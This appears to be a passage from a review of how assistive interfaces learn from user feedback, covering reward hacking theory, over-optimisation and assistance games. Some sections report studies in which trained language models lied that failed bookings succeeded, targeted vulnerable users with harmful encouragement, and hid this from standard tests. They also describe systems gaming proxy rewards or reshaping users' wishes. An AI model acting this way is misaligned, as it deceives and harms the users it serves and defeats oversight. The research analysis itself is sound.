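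UCLA Samueli's announcement, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), says the participant couldn't complete the longer task without the copilot. But the study's supplement lists attempts without the copilot only for the shorter task, and all of them failed.

The copilot also helps only people whose brain signals the decoder can already use. Two other people with spinal cord injuries came for one day, but their attempted leg movements didn't produce clear enough signals, and the researchers didn't search for other actions to try. The paralysed participant in the main experiment needed a retrained decoder for two of his five sessions, and the researchers left out another day when he was in strong pain and they couldn't train a good decoder.

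Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), calls the study a preliminary proof of concept. He points out that it had one patient and no control group, and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

### Human effort compared

| System | Known in advance | What people supply | Human time or staffing | Result |
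|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | One task and how success looks | Detector examples, 20–30 demonstrations, corrections, some resets | About 5 minutes for the detector, a few more for demonstrations, then 1–2.5 hours of supervision (6 for the timing belt) | 100% on 12 skills |
| Dual-actor fine-tuning | The tasks; a general robot model | Physical corrections, which become words | Training within 101 minutes | 100% |
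| BEE | The task; a general robot model | Corrections | Same amount of robot practice as its rivals | 91.2% on average |
| HELP | The task; a general robot model | Remote corrections, recovery demonstrations, resets | Two people for 12 robots | 80–95% on four tasks |
| VLAC | A written goal; a general reward model | Optional demonstrations and guidance | Up to 200 robot attempts | About 90%, or up to 100% with guidance |
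| EEG cursor copilot | All nine target positions | Brain signals throughout use | Decoder training, repeated in two of the paralysed participant's five sessions | 3.9 times as many targets per minute for him |
| EEG arm copilot | What blocks and crosses look like, and what to do with them | Brain signals throughout use | Same decoder training | 10 of 32 single moves for him, up from 0 |

The hours reported for the robot systems come from able-bodied operators with good controls, so they are a poor guide to how long a disabled user would need to teach the same skills. With the EEG copilots, the user also has to keep working after training. In the longer arm task, the paralysed participant took a median of about 49 seconds per pick or placement.

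## How the learned system can pursue the wrong objective

Every system described so far raises a number it can measure, such as the share of attempts after which the user presses "success". That number is a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the user wants, which the system can't measure. It can rise without helping the user because of the designer's reward, the user's feedback or changes in the user.

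The designer may write a reward that doesn't fit the user. For example, one penalty drew the quadrotor towards its landing pad regardless of where the pilot wanted to go. A badly chosen time offset in MIMI also makes the system pursue the wrong objective, as does an empowerment bonus when the user wants a door shut.

The system may learn from inaccurate feedback about whether it succeeded. A typist may leave a wrong word in place because deleting it takes effort, and ASHA may label a failed attempt with a task the user only started later.

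The system may also change the user. If someone stops asking for the things a robot does badly, the robot's measured success rate rises even though it is no better.

### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

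$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy and makes the user worse off. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of rooms higher than another that is worth more to the owner, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy seems safe.

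That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing has a proxy score of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day has a true value of 1 but a proxy score of 0, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a set of policies includes even a small region in which the action probabilities vary continuously, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies that do well, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem. If the set is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant.

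The theorem implies that if two users rank even one pair of policies differently, a fixed, task-agnostic reward is hackable for at least one of them, because it can't match both users' rankings. The exceptions are constant rewards and users who don't care what happens at all. Adding a potential-based reward to the user's own reward is still safe.

But a proxy reward counts as "hackable" if some change of policy would raise it while leaving the user worse off, even if training never finds that change. A crash penalty is hackable for nearly everyone, and most users would still welcome it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It also counts behaviour that would please the user but score badly on the proxy, which a learner is unlikely to find. They conclude that designers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Some interfaces already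 do this to a degree. Reddy and colleagues' alpha rule keeps the copilot close to the pilot's suggestion, and ORBIT's imitation loss keeps the interface close to recorded actions.

People now also use "reward hacking" for cases where the reward is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in its environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes such cases. ASHA's robot trains in a simulator, so it could in principle learn a behaviour that works only there.

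### Over-optimisation in measured cases

Early experiments found that the true reward typically rises with the proxy for a while, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings in 2022 and found reward hacking in five. In 2023, Leo Gao (not the Gao behind X2T and ORBIT), Schulman and Hilton studied rewards learned from preference data. The true reward at first grew with the square root of how far training had moved the policy from its starting point, then stalled or declined.

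The same thing still happens. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained by reinforcement learning on legal questions showed it within 45 of 476 training steps:

| Training step | Proxy reward | True accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also got longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

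How far a proxy can safely be optimised depends on how much feedback it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured this using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge. This model compared pairs of answers, and much smaller models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons to predict the results. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers then took the answer that the small model scored highest out of up to 8,192 and scored it with the large model.

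Their theory puts a ceiling on the improvement:

$$\Delta \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in the true quality of the answers, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $K$ is the optimisation budget, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original policies. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

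With $p = 1$, the improvement is at most $3.0\sigma$ with 50 comparisons and $3.7\sigma$ with 500, so ten times the feedback raises the limit by only about 22%. In the experiments, the best true score achieved grew about as slowly as the theory predicts ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest model with noiseless labels). A curve in $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well ($R^2 = 0.990$), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

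These numbers don't transfer directly to a gaze interface. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, but an interface that learns what one glance means usually learns something about similar glances too, so 50 button presses may teach it more than 50 comparisons would. The judge was also a model, and it labelled hundreds of thousands of pairs, more than a user could label without tiring. Still, the result suggests that an interface with little feedback from its user should stay fairly close to its initial behaviour.

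The harm from a proxy's errors also depends on which answers it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the ranking of the best answers with proxies that reverse the ranking of the worst. Errors among the best answers cause most of the harm, because optimisation moves the policy towards those answers. Such a proxy can look acceptable under light optimisation, but performance collapses as optimisation continues. In an interface, the best-scoring attempts are those the user has confirmed, so the most worrying errors are failures mistaken for successes.

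One common remedy, which the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes, is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. This helps with errors caused by having little data, but if one user consistently misjudges a certain kind of failure, all the models will learn the same mistake. Another remedy is to keep collecting feedback as the policy changes, as most assistive interfaces already do. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

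### A better success rate for a worse interface

In an invented example, a user tries two interfaces, A and B, and confirms 95% of real successes with each. A succeeds more often, but the user marks more of B's failures as successes.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that really succeed | 80% | 70% |
| Real successes the user confirms | 95% | 95% |
| Failures that pass as successes | 10% | 50% |
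| Measured success | $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$ | $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.815$ |

Any method that maximises confirmed successes will select B. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the proxy and the true reward rank A and B in opposite orders.

The user might mistake B's failures for successes. Perhaps B tends to bring the wrong pill bottle and the user can't read the label from where they sit, while A tends to drop the bottle on the floor. Skalse and colleagues mention a real case from 2017, in which a learned reward model wrongly rewarded a robot for placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

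If 10% of B's failures passed, as with A, B's measured success would be 0.695 and the system would choose correctly. B's measured success exceeds A's only when more than about 38% of B's failures pass. So a user can misreport fairly often without doing harm, provided the rate is similar for every interface.

More data makes the mistake more likely. B comes out ahead about two thirds of the time with 50 attempts on each interface, when chance still has a large effect on the result, and about 97% of the time with 1,000.

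In the ASHA study, participants' button presses matched the simulator's record of success or failure on 98% of attempts. If half of the attempts failed, and every mismatch was a failure marked as a success, then participants marked 4% of failures as successes, which is far too few to cause this problem. But the task was simple and participants could see it clearly. The overall match rate also becomes less informative as an interface improves. If an interface succeeds 95% of the time, the match rate could be 98% even if users mark 40% of its failures as successes.

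A carer could detect the problem by checking some of the confirmed successes. About 1 in 40 of A's are actually failures, compared with nearly 1 in 5 of B's, so checking 50 from each would find about one error for A and nine for B. The check requires a second person who knows what the user wanted and can inspect the result.

### Influence on the person giving feedback

So far, we have assumed that the user's wishes stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add a variable $\theta_t$ for the state of mind behind the user's judgments at time $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes $P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so the machine's actions can change the user as well as the world. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

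In one example, a man doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but once it has converted him, he wants more of them. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple case with only two states of mind, where the change is certain and permanent. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could be, changing them is always optimal when the planning horizon is long enough.

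An invented example of a robot arm shows how this might happen without any persuasion. Suppose someone asks for tea five times a day and water five times a day, and always gives honest feedback. The arm succeeds with tea 40% of the time and with water 90% of the time, so it averages 6.5 successes a day. If it stopped trying to make tea, it would average only 4.5. But if the person gave up on tea after ten days and asked for water ten times a day instead, the arm would then average 9. It would make up the 20 lost successes in eight days and be ahead after that.

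Current interfaces such as ASHA and ORBIT learn from what happens within an attempt, so they can't credit an action for making the user easier to please next month. But a short horizon doesn't remove every harmful incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which only a system with a short horizon would choose, because it gets a click now and disappoints people later.

It is also hard to say what the system should optimise instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. These are five:

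| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the start | Can hold them to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves them satisfied |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they would have changed without it | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
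| Every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must prefer the system to inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

TAMER, the method in which a trainer scores an agent as it acts, is in the first row. The virtual dog study showed that people score the same behaviour higher after seeing worse behaviour, so an interface that learned over a long enough period could get higher scores later by performing badly at first.

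The objectives that most strictly limit changes in the user would suit assistive interfaces poorly, because users are supposed to change. People who learn to control a robotic arm with their gaze may start to want things they had given up on, and few would call that manipulation.

### Language models trained on thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the feedback comes from people the system can influence. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it to produce more replies like those rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in total.

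In the booking conversations, a simulated user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the problem. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

In therapy-like conversations, the researchers made only some users respond positively to harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original model.

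The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved scores on those standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

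Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and chose situations in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback isn't realistic for most users but argue that the 2% result makes this less important. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

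### What carries over to gaze and typing

The booking result depends on users rating an outcome they can't see, which users of assistive interfaces often have to do. Someone who controls a computer by eye may have only an on-screen message as evidence that an email was sent, and someone who sends a robot to turn off the stove in the next room may have only the robot's report. If the interface learns from their approval, a false report of success can receive as much reward as a true one.

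An assistive interface also learns from one person, so it doesn't have to identify the vulnerable 2% of users. If that person never notices a certain kind of error, this affects all of the training data. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to get worse when each user has their own model.

Other parts of the result transfer poorly to assistive interfaces. The Llama model could already write a plausible lie before it was trained on ratings. A network that turns 128 gaze numbers into seven torques doesn't produce language, so it would have to happen on a movement that looks like success. With about 50 button presses, it has little opportunity to find such a movement and learn to repeat it, whereas Williams and colleagues' model had thousands of conversations of each type.

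The risk is greater for interfaces that include a language model. CASPER, for instance, suggests a goal and waits for the user to accept or reject it. Liu and colleagues didn't train it on these responses, but if a designer did, it would get more reward for suggesting whatever the user tends to accept, and a tired user might accept goals they didn't really want. Word prediction has the same weakness, since it is easier for users to accept a suggestion than to spell out something else with their eyes.

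### Assistance games

The main response to these problems is to stop treating the feedback as the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced the assistance game, which Fern and colleagues had described under another name in 2014. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which stands for the goal. The machine starts with a probability distribution $p(\theta)$ and updates it based on the person's actions.

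A button press in such a game is evidence about what happened, and earns the machine nothing by itself. Suppose the machine knows how often the user confirms a real success, $c$, and how often a failure passes, $f$. It can then work back from the measured success $m$ to the real success rate:

$$\frac{m - f}{c - f}$$

For interface A, this gives $(0.78 - 0.10)/(0.95 - 0.10) = 0.80$, and for interface B, $(0.815 - 0.50)/(0.95 - 0.50) = 0.70$, so the machine correctly chooses A.

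But the assistance game corrects the mistake only if its model of the user already specifies that half of B's failures pass. If the model instead assumes that 10% of failures pass for both interfaces, it estimates B's success at 0.84 and chooses B, as the simpler method does.

Until recently, assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with around $10^{400}$, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. One part of its network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a search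 procedure uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does.

With a simulated builder, AssistanceZero cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158 and built 27% of the house itself. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke a block that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the other misplaced blocks too.

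This result is impressive, but it required knowledge that human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning was meant to do without. The distribution $p(\theta)$ came from a dataset of houses. The tests used new houses from the same dataset, so they don't measure how the assistant would respond to someone who wanted to build a bridge. The designers also needed a formula for the reward, which gave +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

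The user model took the most care, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions. Two assumed that people play almost optimally, and predicted real players poorly. One of these completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people, who could all use the game's controls. An equivalent model for a gaze interface would have to predict where a person looks for each thing they might want, which the designer doesn't know for a new user with an unusual way of signalling.

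Laidlaw and colleagues even count Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's method, which Reddy and colleagues wanted to replace in 2018, among the earlier small assistance games. The assistance game also fixes $\theta$ at the start, so it does not model a user whose wishes change.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why a system can't learn the user model and the user's goals together without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to work out both $R$ and $p$.

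Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner always connects them. Take a person who looks at the left switch:

| What they want | How they turn wants into glances | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The left switch | They look at what they want | A look to the left |
| The right switch | They look away from what they want | A look to the left |
| Neither | They look left whatever they want | A look to the left |

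The first two rows are Ann and Bob, the users with opposite gaze habits. More recordings wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with that behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra symbols to write down, so a person's real wishes and their exact opposites are about equally simple. Explanations like the one in the third row are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because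 human biases are complicated.

An observer needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or how sensibly they pursue it, that don't come from observation. The paper suggests looking for a small set of these assumptions and learning the rest from data.

A success button relies on an assumption of this kind, because it can distinguish Ann from Bob only if we assume that a press means the user got what they wanted. A user with the opposite goals who pressed the button after every failure would produce the same data. Still, this assumption is much weaker than a full model of how a person's eyes move, and for most users it is easy to believe.

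A designer can also test when the user presses the button by setting a few tasks with known outcomes. These trials bring back some of the supervised calibration that the button was meant to replace. They would be informative about interface B only if they included failures that are hard to spot, such as a robot programmed to bring the wrong pill bottle.
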